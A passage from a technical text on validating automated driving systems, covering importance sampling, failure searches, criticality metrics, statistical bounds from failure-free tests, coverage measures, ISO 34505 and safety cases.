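Here *n* is the number of runs and *xᵢ* is the scenario in run *i*. *F* is 1 if the vehicle fails and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w* is *p*, the scenario's probability in real traffic, divided by *q*, its probability in the test. A scenario that is 500 times more common in the test than on the road has a weight of 1/500.

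Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is dangerously close, and testers make half of their 1,000 runs close ones. Each close run has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the ADS fails 50 of the close runs and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. With plain sampling, 1,000 runs would probably have contained no failures.

The same example shows how the method can go wrong. The ordinary cut-ins have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or almost 2. If the ADS also failed just one of those, the estimate would jump to 21 in 10,000. Testers therefore need a good idea of where the failures are before they start. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) calls choosing the test distribution the main challenge, particularly when there are many parameters.

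Estimating the probability of failure is easier in small problems. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) includes a simple car-following example in which the failures occupy a small region near the edge of the permitted starting conditions. The true failure probability, estimated from 100 million plain samples, was about 0.8%. The importance-sampling estimate approached this value quickly, while the bound from plain sampling varied considerably.

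### A sampling study: Autoware in simulated traffic

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 ADS. The tests ran in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track, which has junctions, roundabouts and a stretch of main road, filled with other vehicles. At each dangerous moment, the program picked the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made it more likely to do something risky. Because each run spans many time steps, its weight is the product of the ratios for all the steps.

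After about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles. The baseline rate, for human drivers in Michigan, is 3.00 per million miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often. With simulated human drivers only, the same traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles.

That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match real crash statistics. They also gave Autoware the true positions of all objects, so the result doesn't measure its perception. Importance sampling is also hardly necessary for a system that crashes every 330 miles, since plain sampling would soon reveal the problem. The method matters most for an ADS that is about as safe as a human driver, and such a system is a harder test of the method. The program used a model of human driving in place of the ADS to decide which moments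 were dangerous, so it may undersample situations that people handle easily but the ADS does not.

### Searching for failures

In a search, testers run a few scenarios, score each by how dangerous it was, change the most dangerous ones slightly and run them again. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) lists tools that do this with evolutionary algorithms, simulated annealing, Bayesian optimization or reinforcement learning. Some tools stop at the first failure, while others look for as many failures as possible or for the most severe.

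Each failure shows how the ADS behaves, at least in that simulator, and gives engineers something to start fixing. But the share of runs that fail measures how well the search finds failures, so an ADS that collides in 90% of the runs may still be very safe on the road.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in commercial software for automated trucks. In their scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway. They kept the cut-in fixed and varied the error in the truck's measurement of the car's position.

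They compared two search methods with plain random sampling. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning program chooses the measurement error at each moment. It earns a higher reward for causing a collision and for using errors that are likely to occur. In diffusion-based failure sampling, a generative model produces whole sequences of errors, and the researchers repeatedly retrain it on the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together. Each method had 1,000 training runs before the final comparison:

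| Method | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | None |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% of runs |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 9 |

Random sampling alone would not have exposed any failures in the truck's handling of this cut-in, but 2,000 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 700. A simple driver model common in academic studies crashed in 40.1% of its random runs, so methods that succeed on such models may not work on commercial software, although both searches did here.

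Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions than the diffusion model (280 compared with nine), but it kept finding the same pattern of errors. The diffusion model's failures were more varied and much more probable, about as probable as ordinary random errors, so they may be more useful to an engineer.

### Reaching every dangerous region

A search can miss failures because dangerous scenarios may form several separate regions within the parameter ranges. In the cut-in, one region might consist of short gaps, and another of longer gaps with low sun. A search that starts near the first region will move toward shorter gaps and may never reach the second. Neurohr and colleagues point out that testers who miss a whole region cannot claim to have tested all critical cases. They suggest repeating the search with other starting points and step lengths.

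The number of collisions a search method finds does not show how varied they are. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compared its own search method with two older tools, AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, by the number of distinct types of collision each found. Methods with similar collision totals differed greatly in variety. The new method found 9 to 12 types in each run. Both older tools eventually stopped finding new types, so a team using only one of them might have concluded that there were no more to find.

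No published search method is guaranteed to reach every region. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 papers and listed coverage among the open issues. The most practical response is to combine methods, such as by adding a coarse grid and some random runs to the search. Song and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after interviewing 13 practitioners at seven companies in Sweden and finding that every approach had weaknesses.

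### Whether the metric measures danger

A search needs a score for each run, usually a criticality metric such as time to collision. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, which assumes that both vehicles keep their current speeds. In the concrete cut-in, it is 2.0 seconds.

Now suppose the other car cuts in only 5 metres ahead, at the same 30 m/s as the automated vehicle. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, which counts as perfectly safe. But if the other car then brakes at 6 m/s², the reference driver hits it after about 1.5 seconds. Time headway, the gap divided by the vehicle's own speed, is only 0.17 seconds, which does indicate the danger.

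De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe five families of criticality metrics in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*. Four are based on the distances between vehicles, the braking or steering needed to avoid a crash, the energy of the impact, and the uncertainty about what people will do. The fifth combines several metrics. They conclude that no single metric suits all scenarios. A combination covers more cases, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each metric.

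Neurohr and colleagues want evidence that a metric reflects real danger. They add that a metric can only capture influences that the scenario's parameters vary and the simulator computes correctly. Testers can check whether runs with bad scores tend to end in simulated collisions, but real crashes are too rare to provide much confirmation. De Gelder and colleagues still list validating metrics as a research gap.

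### Where to set the threshold

Testers also need a threshold that separates critical scenarios from the rest. A single value of time to collision does this badly, as the reference driver shows:

| Closing speed | Distance the reference driver needs | Time to collision at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.8 m | 1.2 s |
| 10 m/s | 15.8 m | 1.6 s |
| 15 m/s | 30.0 m | 2.0 s |
| 20 m/s | 48.3 m | 2.4 s |

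Suppose testers select only cut-ins with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds at the lane marking. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, they would leave out a cut-in with a gap of 27 metres (1.8 seconds), although the reference driver could not avoid that collision. At 5 m/s, they would include a cut-in with a gap of 7 metres (1.4 seconds), which the reference driver can handle.

A threshold is easier to defend if it has a physical or statistical basis. Warner and colleagues classed a collision as unavoidable if the truck would have needed to brake at more than 7 m/s², the most its brakes could deliver. Liu and colleagues took their thresholds from human behaviour in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They calculated the braking that each test case required and classed the case as high-risk if fewer than 1% of the recorded drivers had braked that hard. They classed cases that required harder braking than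 any recorded driver had used as infeasible and did not test them.

That last limit depends on the recording. Drivers seldom brake as hard as their cars allow, so a larger data set would probably contain harder braking, and some "infeasible" cases would become feasible. An ADS that reacts faster than a person might also avoid them. Neurohr and colleagues mention another approach, in which people label scenarios as critical or harmless and a program learns the threshold from the labels. The threshold still depends on human judgement, but the labels make that judgement explicit.

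### When a small change makes a big difference

Most of these methods assume that a small change in the scenario causes a small change in the result. Without this assumption, a pass at 20 metres would give no evidence about the result at 21 metres.

The assumption is reasonable for brakes, but less so for perception software that uses machine learning, because a slight change in an image can change what a neural network recognizes. Suppose an ADS normally reacts in 0.75 seconds, but when the sun is low and the other car is 31 to 33 metres ahead, the network mistakes the car for part of a truck farther away and the ADS takes 2.6 seconds to react. It then needs 34.3 metres to avoid a crash, so it crashes at those distances, even though it passes the tests at 16, 20, 30 and 35 metres.

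This failure would probably fall between grid points. Boundary tests would miss it because the ADS passes the hardest avoidable case. A search would have nothing to guide it towards the failure, since the ADS appears to pass the runs at 30 and 35 metres comfortably. Random sampling does not depend on the assumption, so its estimate stays correct on average, but a few thousand runs could easily contain no example of the failure.

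In a second kind of test, which checks individual driving skills, Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that an ADS that passes one case would also pass similar cases. The harder the case, the narrower the range of similar cases they include. Using this assumption, they claimed 95% confidence in Autoware's handling of cut-ins after it avoided a collision in all 36 cases tested, each run three times. But in the roundabout of the same simulated track, a bug made Autoware get stuck only when another vehicle entered at one particular relative position. The developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. No one had found it by testing neighbouring cases, and the confidence figure for cut-ins depends on the assumption that no such bug exists there.

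In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available driving systems for a related property they call rationality, meaning that a system that passes a difficult test should also pass easier ones. Most lacked this property or behaved inconsistently when started partway through a manoeuvre they had already completed. Commercial systems may do better, but a developer would need to demonstrate this, for example by rerunning a sample of passed tests with small random changes. Any failure would disprove the assumption, while many passes would make it more plausible.

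### Unrealistic and unavoidable scenarios

A common objection to generated scenarios is that they could never happen, or that no driver could survive them. In their review of generative AI for testing, Song and colleagues describe obtaining realistic and relevant scenarios as a key challenge. Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do and so reject good systems. They also warn that a test can be too easy to reveal a bad system. For example, if a vehicle reaches a green light without having to change its speed, the test cannot distinguish careful from reckless driving.

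One reply is to sort the collisions afterwards by whether the truck could have avoided them. Warner and colleagues found nine collisions with the diffusion model. Four were unavoidable by the time the truck could respond, and they attributed the other five to the planning software. This division is debatable, because the truck's own earlier mistake can make a collision unavoidable.

Another reply is to build realism into the search. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversarial car to cause collisions, but rewarded it only when it had kept a safe distance beforehand. It then replayed the car's most successful behaviour while varying the starting positions and speeds. Given 4,000 evaluations each, the two steps together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone, which outperformed random actions and a genetic algorithm. The roughly 200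 failures per system were grouped into about 12 patterns, few enough for a person to examine. The simulator was two-dimensional and the tested systems were simple, so the gain might differ for a commercial ADS.

A developer who used *Dynasto*'s definition of "valid" unchanged would discard the failures that the requirement forbids. Its safe distance allows for the car ahead braking to a standstill. With the method's own parameters, a car at 20 m/s that cuts in ahead of one at 30 m/s must leave a gap of 61 metres. The method would therefore discard any collision after a 20-metre cut-in as the other driver's fault, even though the reference driver can avoid it.

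It is usually better to keep and label scenarios that are rare or in which a collision is unavoidable. Cut-ins that make a collision unavoidable are still useful for comparing impact speeds, and rare scenarios can be given lower weights.

### What ISO 34505 prescribes

ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), sets out a procedure for evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases for Level 3 and above. Testers must first make sure that the scenarios are realisable and in a well-defined format. They relate each scenario to the requirements, the ODD and the purpose of the test. They then select scenarios, rank them, extend them into test cases and trim the set.

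The standard describes three properties that can help testers rank scenarios. Exposure is how likely a scenario is to occur. Complexity reflects how many factors could influence the driving task. Criticality reflects the risk, and testers can estimate it before the run as a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the expected relative speed at impact. The definition does not fix the weights, so two teams could rank the same cut-ins differently.

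A test case must have an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. For a cut-in near the reference driver's limit, it might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Cut-in 0417 |
| Objective | Check that the ADS avoids a barely avoidable collision |
| Inputs | Speeds of 30 and 20 m/s, gap of 16 m, dry road |
| Steps | Let the ADS settle for 5 s, start the lane change, record until the gap stops shrinking |
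| Platform | Simulation, with a sample repeated on a track |
| Expected result | No collision |

Testers check that the run starts correctly and monitor it. Afterwards, they compare the specified test with the one that took place. If the other car actually crossed the marking 18 metres ahead, for example, the ADS passed an easier test than intended. Testers also assess whether the simulation was valid and how likely the executed scenario is in reality, and this is the formal point for dealing with complaints about realism. They must be able to trace each result to its scenario and requirement. The standard gives recommendations for coverage, not requirements. Developers may depart from a requirement only if they document why the objective is still met.

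## Verification stage: what a set of passed tests shows

After the runs, the developer has to work out what the testers' list of passes and failures proves about the vehicle. Neurohr and colleagues want evidence that the testers have combined the results into a statement that supports the safety case, and that claims about how well the tests cover a scenario class rest on sound statistics.

The simplest summary of test results is a pass rate, such as "the ADS passed 99.9% of 10,000 cut-ins". Neurohr and colleagues accept such a figure for comfort functions but doubt that it suits safety goals. The rate depends on how testers picked the runs, so they suggest estimating how likely a random scenario from the class is to be critical, and stating the confidence in that estimate. The rate also doesn't distinguish a collision at 2 m/s from one at 10 m/s. The PEGASUS project dealt with this by judging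 each run on four aspects: safety distances, absence of a collision, causality and mitigation.

### The bound for failure-free tests

Suppose testers draw *n* cut-ins at random, with the same frequencies as in real traffic, and the ADS passes them all. If it fails in a random cut-in with probability *p*, it passes one run with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely an unbroken series of passes becomes. For 95% confidence, testers look for the value of *p* at which that likelihood has dropped to 5%:

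**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

***p* ≈ 3/*n***

If an ADS passes all 3,000 runs, the upper bound on its failure probability is 0.001 per cut-in. An ADS with a higher failure probability would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The actual probability may be far lower, but showing that would take more runs.

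If a car cuts in once every 100 km (an illustrative figure), the bound becomes 0.001/100, or 10⁻⁵ failures per kilometre. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year could then have about one collision every seven years that the reference driver would have avoided. To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, the ADS has to pass 3 million random cut-ins. At one second per run, a thousand computers would need 50 minutes to run them all.

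The same formula gives the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for road tests. A fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres to encounter 3 million cut-ins. Random testing in simulation therefore skips the uneventful driving between cut-ins, but it must still simulate all 3 million cut-ins.

A single failure among the *n* runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. In practice, the team will fix the fault and test the new version, which gives the system another chance to pass by luck. Suppose 14 successive versions all fail in one cut-in in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs, so there is about an even chance that at least one will. If the team releases that version and reports only its 3,000 passes, the 95% confidence is misleading.

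### Adding up the scenario classes

Cut-ins are only one class of scenario. To cover the whole ODD, the developer multiplies how often each class occurs (its exposure, *eᵢ*) by the probability of failure in it (*pᵢ*) and adds the results:

**failures per km = Σ *eᵢ* · *pᵢ***

With three classes and 3,000 failure-free runs in each, the bounds might look like this:

| Scenario class | How often it occurs | Bound per event | Bound per km |
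|---|---|---|---|
| A slower car cuts in | Once in 100 km | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ |
| The car ahead brakes hard | Once in 1,000 km | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| A vehicle comes the wrong way | Once in 1,000,000 km | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ |

Cut-ins account for about 90% of the total bound, so further runs are most useful there. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes covering combinations of the influential factors first, then adding random runs in proportion to the square root of exposure. If testers divided the 9,000 runs among the three classes by the square-root rule, cut-ins would get about 6,800, hard braking 2,100 and wrong-way vehicles 70. The total bound would fall from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. But after only 70 passes, the ADS could still fail in 4% of encounters with wrong-way vehicles, and an authority might not accept that possibility, however rare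 such encounters are.

The sum of the bounds does not necessarily have the same confidence level as each bound. If each of 20 independent bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. To be 95% confident in all of them, testers have to use roughly 6/*n* for each class, which doubles the number of runs needed for the same bound.

This sum counts failures without measuring the harm they cause. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), by Op den Camp and de Gelder, adds a third factor, the consequences of a crash, such as the severity of injuries. Combining exposure, crash probability and consequences across all scenarios in the ODD gives the residual risk, the risk that remains when the vehicle goes on the road. Op den Camp and de Gelder consider this a fair basis for approval because people already understand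 risk.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes how testers can sometimes show that a collision probability is small with fewer runs, by splitting it into two factors. Suppose the ADS collides only when it detects the other car late. In 10,000 random cut-ins, it detects the car late 20 times, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0029 on the probability of late detection. Testers then run 1,000 cut-ins with late detection and see no collision, which gives a bound of 0.003. The product of the two bounds is about 9 × 10⁻⁶, and showing this directly would take about 345,000 runs without a collision. However, the combined confidence is only about 90%, and testers must show that the late detections in the second set resemble those in the first. If they delayed detection by a fixed 0.3 seconds, but glare sometimes delays it by a full second, the product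 is not a valid bound on the collision probability.

### What the bound presupposes

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in its assumptions:

- **Representative sampling.** If real traffic contains twice as many close cut-ins as the test distribution, and the ADS fails only in close ones, its real failure rate is twice the estimate. The exposure has to be right too. De Gelder and colleagues note that the literature on automated driving rarely discusses how uncertain estimates of exposure are.
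- **Independent runs.** If testers run 300 different cut-ins ten times each, and repetitions always give the same result, they have 300 independent results, not 3,000. This happens in practice. Li and colleagues report that a test generator called DoppelTest produced 52 accidents, of which only four were really different.
- **A valid simulator.** If the simulated sensors are too fast, some of the passes would be collisions on the road.
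- **No missing class.** Suppose the developer forgot a class that occurs once in 10,000 km, and the ADS fails in 1% of such scenarios. That adds 10⁻⁶ failures per kilometre, a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁸, and no test result gives any hint of it.
- **Unchanged software.** Like test kilometres, the 3 million passes count in full only for the version that produced them.

More passed runs would shrink the bound, but even after 3 billion passes it would still depend on the same five assumptions.

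### What coverage measures

Many teams summarize their testing by its coverage instead of a failure rate. De Gelder and colleagues reviewed the measures in use and concluded that no single measure captures coverage. They distinguish coverage, the breadth of a set of scenarios, from completeness, which is whether each scenario description contains everything that matters. For example, a description needs to include the other car's colour only if the ADS responds to it.

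| Coverage of | What testers count | What a gap can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD | Conditions, such as night or rain, that appear in at least one scenario | A condition nobody tested |
| Scenario classes | Classes, such as "a truck cuts in on a curve", that appear in the tests | A class nobody tested |
| Parameters | Parts of each range, such as gaps from 5 to 10 metres, that the tests reach | Values nobody tested |
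| The system's internals | Neurons that the tests activate, or decision settings that affect a result | Software the tests never exercised |

Coverage of the ODD and of scenario classes is indirectly related to risk, because it supports the assumption that no class is missing. Parameter coverage is related to risk only when it counts combinations of values. One method that de Gelder and colleagues describe counts each parameter separately, so a test set could get full credit for including a 5-metre gap and a closing speed of 15 m/s even if no test combined them. Coverage of the system's internals has the weakest connection to risk, since a neuron can be active in a thousand easy cut-ins and still contribute to a crash in a hard one.

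None of the four gives a failure probability. One run in every class achieves 100% class coverage, but a single pass is compatible with a failure probability of up to 95%.

The score also depends on how finely a developer divides the scenarios, so a developer could honestly report very different scores for the same drives. Schallau and colleagues tested their tree of features on 100 simulated drives of five minutes each. They treated every vehicle in turn as the one under test, which gave them 1,104 hours of driving in 113,767 segments. When only the road, lanes and signs defined the classes, the segments covered 100% of them. With the full tree, which added traffic, weather and time of day, the same segments covered 26% and missed 3,702 classes.

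A low score does not always mean that something is missing. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of rain inside a tunnel, a combination that tests do not need to cover. Some of Schallau and colleagues' missing combinations might be equally unimportant. Because 3,702 classes are too many to check by hand, Schallau's team looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found only five, including overtaking at a red light.

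Weighting the classes by exposure makes coverage reflect risk more closely. In an intermediate version of the tree that combined the road with the other road users, 15 classes contained 75% of the segments. A team that tested only those 15 would cover about 4% of the possible classes but three-quarters of the simulated traffic. Neither figure is enough alone, because the remaining quarter could contain most of the risk.

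### When random testing finds more

The most direct attempt to connect scenario tests with risk is *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, in which Zhao and colleagues adapt ideas from software reliability. Their central quantity is the probability that the ADS fails in a scenario drawn at random from everything it will meet in its ODD:

**θ = ∫ *I*(*x*) · *Op*(*x*) d*x***

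Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the ADS fails in the concrete scenario *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and *Op*(*x*) describes how likely that scenario is in operation. An ODD lists the possible conditions without their probabilities, so the ODD alone is not enough to calculate θ.

Tests that ignore *Op* can find many faults but barely improve safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Fixing a hundred of those faults may prevent fewer failures than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

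They then ask when scenario-based testing leaves a safer vehicle than driving random kilometres. In their simplest model, the ADS has one fault, which is completely fixed if testing reveals it. Random testing samples scenarios as often as they occur in traffic, while scenario-based testing divides the same number of runs equally among the scenario classes. If the fault affects only one class, scenario-based testing leaves the safer vehicle when that class is rarer than average, and random testing does when it is more common.

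Suppose there are 20 scenario classes and 2,000 runs, and a fault causes a failure in 2% of the scenarios in one class. Scenario-based testing that divides the runs equally puts 100 into that class and has a 13% chance of missing the fault. Random testing has a 67% chance of missing it if the class makes up 1% of traffic, but only about a 0.03% chance if the class makes up 20%.

The model is useful mainly as a counterexample to the belief that chosen scenarios are always more efficient. It leaves out the main advantage of a search, which is that the results of earlier runs guide the choice of later ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the model as a proof of concept and do not apply it to a real vehicle.

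The second proposal is a test of whether a simulator estimates risk well enough. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, an ADS has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The team wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The confidence is only 83%, and doubling the simulated runs raises it to 91%. The team therefore improves the simulator, which then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, and the confidence rises to just over 95%.

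The team then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval applies only to the rate in the simulator, not the rate on the road. The road estimate of 3.4% lies outside it, and the agreed tolerance of two percentage points is more than ten times the interval's margin of error.

This approach works for near misses because they are common. If the ADS fails in one cut-in in 100,000, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures. A simulator that never produces a failure would then match the road data perfectly, whether or not it was accurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and its development. They also note that nobody knows *Op* exactly, that it changes with new roads and roadworks, and that the test gives missed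 hazards and false alarms equal weight, although missed hazards are far more dangerous.

### Whether one test can stand for others

Li and colleagues criticize the field more sharply in a 2025 paper subtitled *What Really Matters and What Doesn't*. They complain that many tests reject good vehicles, an error they call false rejection. As evidence, they cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents generated by the tool AV-Fuzzer. The analysis attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles.

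Their deeper objection is that driving systems lack rationality, meaning that they can fail a test after passing a harder one. They tested eight systems in situations such as merging ahead of an approaching car, and five did this, including all four end-to-end systems. It happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases in the affected situations.

When restarted partway through a manoeuvre, all eight systems accelerated differently than they had without the restart, and seven braked differently. Apollo, an open-source system, needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. Li and colleagues conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible at present and that developers should design systems to be consistent in both respects.

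The experiments are good evidence that passing one hard test does not prove an ADS will pass all the easier ones. A developer who tests cut-ins only at 16 metres, just above the reference driver's limit, cannot assume that the ADS will pass at 25 metres. But the conclusion is too broad, because the 3/*n* bound does not need that assumption. An inconsistent ADS fails in unexpected scenarios, and random sampling includes those scenarios as often as they occur in traffic. Li and colleagues accept that statistical methods can estimate a failure rate. Their objection that these methods need a large number of scenarios concerns the amount of testing, not the validity of the estimate.

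The result about restarts also has another possible explanation. Li and colleagues describe the vehicle's state by its position and speed, but an ADS may also store the earlier positions of other cars and its own planned actions. A restart erases this stored information, so different behaviour afterwards does not prove that the system would be inconsistent in continuous driving. The result still matters for test design, because every simulated scenario has a starting point, and an ADS that has just started may drive differently than it would after an hour on the road.

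Failing an ADS on the requirement for a collision that the reference driver could not avoid either would be a false rejection. The collision still counts towards the residual risk, because it can injure people whoever is to blame.

The same distinction applies to the criticism that incidents per kilometre are a superficial measure and that conflicts and their outcomes matter instead. An ADS that leaves long gaps and slows early may have fewer conflicts, and only exposure and failure probability together account for that benefit.

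### How companies decide that testing is enough

Developers have to make release decisions without waiting for this debate to end. For *In the Driver's Seat*, published in July 2026, Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. They asked nine main questions, invited the interviewees to correct the transcripts, and grouped the answers into themes without a list prepared in advance. The result was 13 challenges in four groups:

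| Group | Challenges | What the interviewees do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Incomplete coverage; unrealistic generated scenarios; databases that lack the variety of real traffic | Keep adding road data and generated scenarios |
| Fidelity | Gap between simulation and reality; difficulty of testing perception; differences between the developed and installed software | Use more realistic simulation; test again after converting the networks |
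| Execution | Unstable test systems; failures that nobody can reproduce; incomplete vehicle logs; shortage of time and equipment | Upload logs to the cloud; no general solution for irreproducible failures |
| Decisions | Unclear acceptance criteria; weak safety arguments for learned systems; no public benchmarks | Call for shared benchmarks; no generally effective solution for the other two |

For a single phase of testing, the companies compare results with requirements, performance measures and coverage. Two interviewees said they also rely on engineering experience when it is unclear whether they have tested enough, and two said time and resources influence how much they test.

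For the whole vehicle, the criteria include avoided collisions, success rates, coverage, certification and accumulated mileage. One company releases its system in stages, each with a mileage target. Another interviewee treated certification tests as a minimum and human driving statistics as the higher standard. Two interviewees looked for "data saturation", the point at which enough kilometres have accumulated and the vehicle still behaves as expected. By the 3/*n* rule, 100,000 km without a failure would support only a claim that the vehicle fails no more than once in about 33,000 km.

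Song and colleagues found no common threshold for when testing is enough. One interviewee used structured safety arguments but still found it hard to define "safe enough", partly because doing so involves ethical and legal judgement. The criteria in the study include no explicit upper bound on residual risk, although some companies may calculate one.

Seven of the nine interviewees were the researchers' contacts, and all described their own companies' work. The study therefore cannot show how common each practice is in the industry. It gives stronger evidence that no standard answer exists, since people at large manufacturers would probably have known of one.

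### Test results in the safety case

Developers often draw a safety case as a tree, for example in goal structuring notation, a standard way of drawing such arguments. The main claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, is at the top, and they break it down until evidence can support each part directly. For collisions after a cut-in, the lower branches might be:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The ADS fails in at most one random cut-in in a million | 3 million passes in simulation |
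| A car cuts in at most once in 100 km | Traffic recordings from the ODD |
| The simulation agrees with reality | Comparisons with track and road measurements |
| The tests include every relevant kind of cut-in | Hazard analysis, class coverage and reasons for omissions |
| A broken component does not cause a collision | Fault analysis under ISO 26262 and tests with deliberate faults |
| The car contains the software that passed | Version records and tests on the car's own computer |

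Passed tests directly support only the first claim, which loses its value if the third is false. The tree shows an assessor this dependence and where more evidence would help, which is often not where the developer has the most.

De Gelder and colleagues describe how SUNRISE, a European project, organizes this step. Assessors first check how well the scenarios cover the ODD and whether each test ran properly. They then combine the results in a safety case, possibly weighting them by exposure, and decide whether the system passes. If the evidence is insufficient, they ask for more tests. A separate audit examines how the manufacturer finds and reduces risks, because if the manufacturer is careless, a system that performs well in these tests may not do so after its next update.

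Testing alone cannot support the strictest reliability claims. Li and colleagues put the required reliability at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. In the example, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h meets one cut-in per hour, so it would have to pass 300 million cut-ins to demonstrate that reliability. A thousand computers could simulate these in three and a half days. It is harder to show that the simulator's pass or fail results are accurate enough for its errors not to matter when the failure rate in question is one in 100 million cut-ins. No practical number of track tests could establish that accuracy.

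Evidence about the design can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an ADS detects cars in two separate ways, one with a camera and one with lidar, and each misses one cut-in in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both fail together in one cut-in in a million, and 3,000 failure-free tests of each could replace 3 million tests of the pair. But heavy spray can impair both sensors at once. If spray causes just 1% of each sensor's misses, and always makes both miss the same cut-in, they fail together about 11 times as often as they would if the misses were independent. The developer therefore needs evidence that the misses are independent, both from analysing the design and from testing in spray as well as in clear weather.

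Bayesian statistics can formally combine such knowledge with test results. Zhao and colleagues favour a conservative version, in which the developer states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some value. The method then calculates the most pessimistic result compatible with both that statement and the tests. The developer doesn't have to claim more prior knowledge than they have, but someone still has to justify the 90%, which Zhao and colleagues consider an open problem for automated vehicles.

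## Returning to earlier stages after testing and deployment

A safety case applies to one version of the software in the traffic of one period. After release, both the software and the traffic change, but a strict waterfall process ends with the assessment of the finished product. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat*, Song and colleagues found that even before release, practitioners may return from later test environments to earlier ones as the software and scenarios evolve. They propose a closed loop in which testers use experience from operation to help choose the next scenarios.

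### A scenario set that goes out of date

Neurohr and colleagues warn that a set of scenario classes that was complete when experts drew it up may no longer be complete by the time the vehicle is on the road. New kinds of vehicles may appear, governments may introduce new traffic rules, and human drivers may change their behaviour in response to automated vehicles. Some changes will be unforeseen. Neurohr and colleagues therefore consider constant monitoring and a built-in update process unavoidable.

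A new rule can make old tests too hard as well as too easy. If a country raised its speed limit for trucks from 80 to 100 km/h, and a truck driving at the limit moved out in front of an automated vehicle travelling at 130 km/h, the closing speed would be about 8 m/s instead of 14. The old distribution of closing speeds would overstate the danger.

Changes in driver behaviour are harder to notice. Suppose drivers learn that automated vehicles always make room, and start cutting in once every 50 km instead of once every 100. The upper bound from 3,000 passed tests then rises from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per kilometre, although the vehicle has not changed. If drivers also leave smaller gaps, even the new bound is wrong, because the testers drew their gaps from the old distribution.

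### One new scenario, from the road to the test bench

Suppose a fleet's monitoring software uploads a recording whenever a vehicle comes within 2 metres of another at speed. In one recording, a car cuts in 28 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s and immediately brakes at 2 m/s² for an exit. The ADS reacts after 0.75 seconds but brakes at only 4 m/s², because it predicts that the other car will hold its speed. A second later it increases its braking to 8 m/s², and the gap stops shrinking at 1.9 metres. If the road had limited braking to 6 m/s², the cars would have collided at a closing speed of almost 4 m/s.

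The team starts with the list of functional scenarios, which includes a cut-in but not one followed by braking. The team therefore adds "A slower car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle and then brakes."

The existing safety requirement applies only if the other car holds its speed, so the new scenario needs its own limit. If the other car brakes at a rate *b* from the moment it crosses the lane marking, the reference driver avoids a collision if

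**gap > *v·t + b·t²/2 + (v + b·t)²/(2(a − b))***

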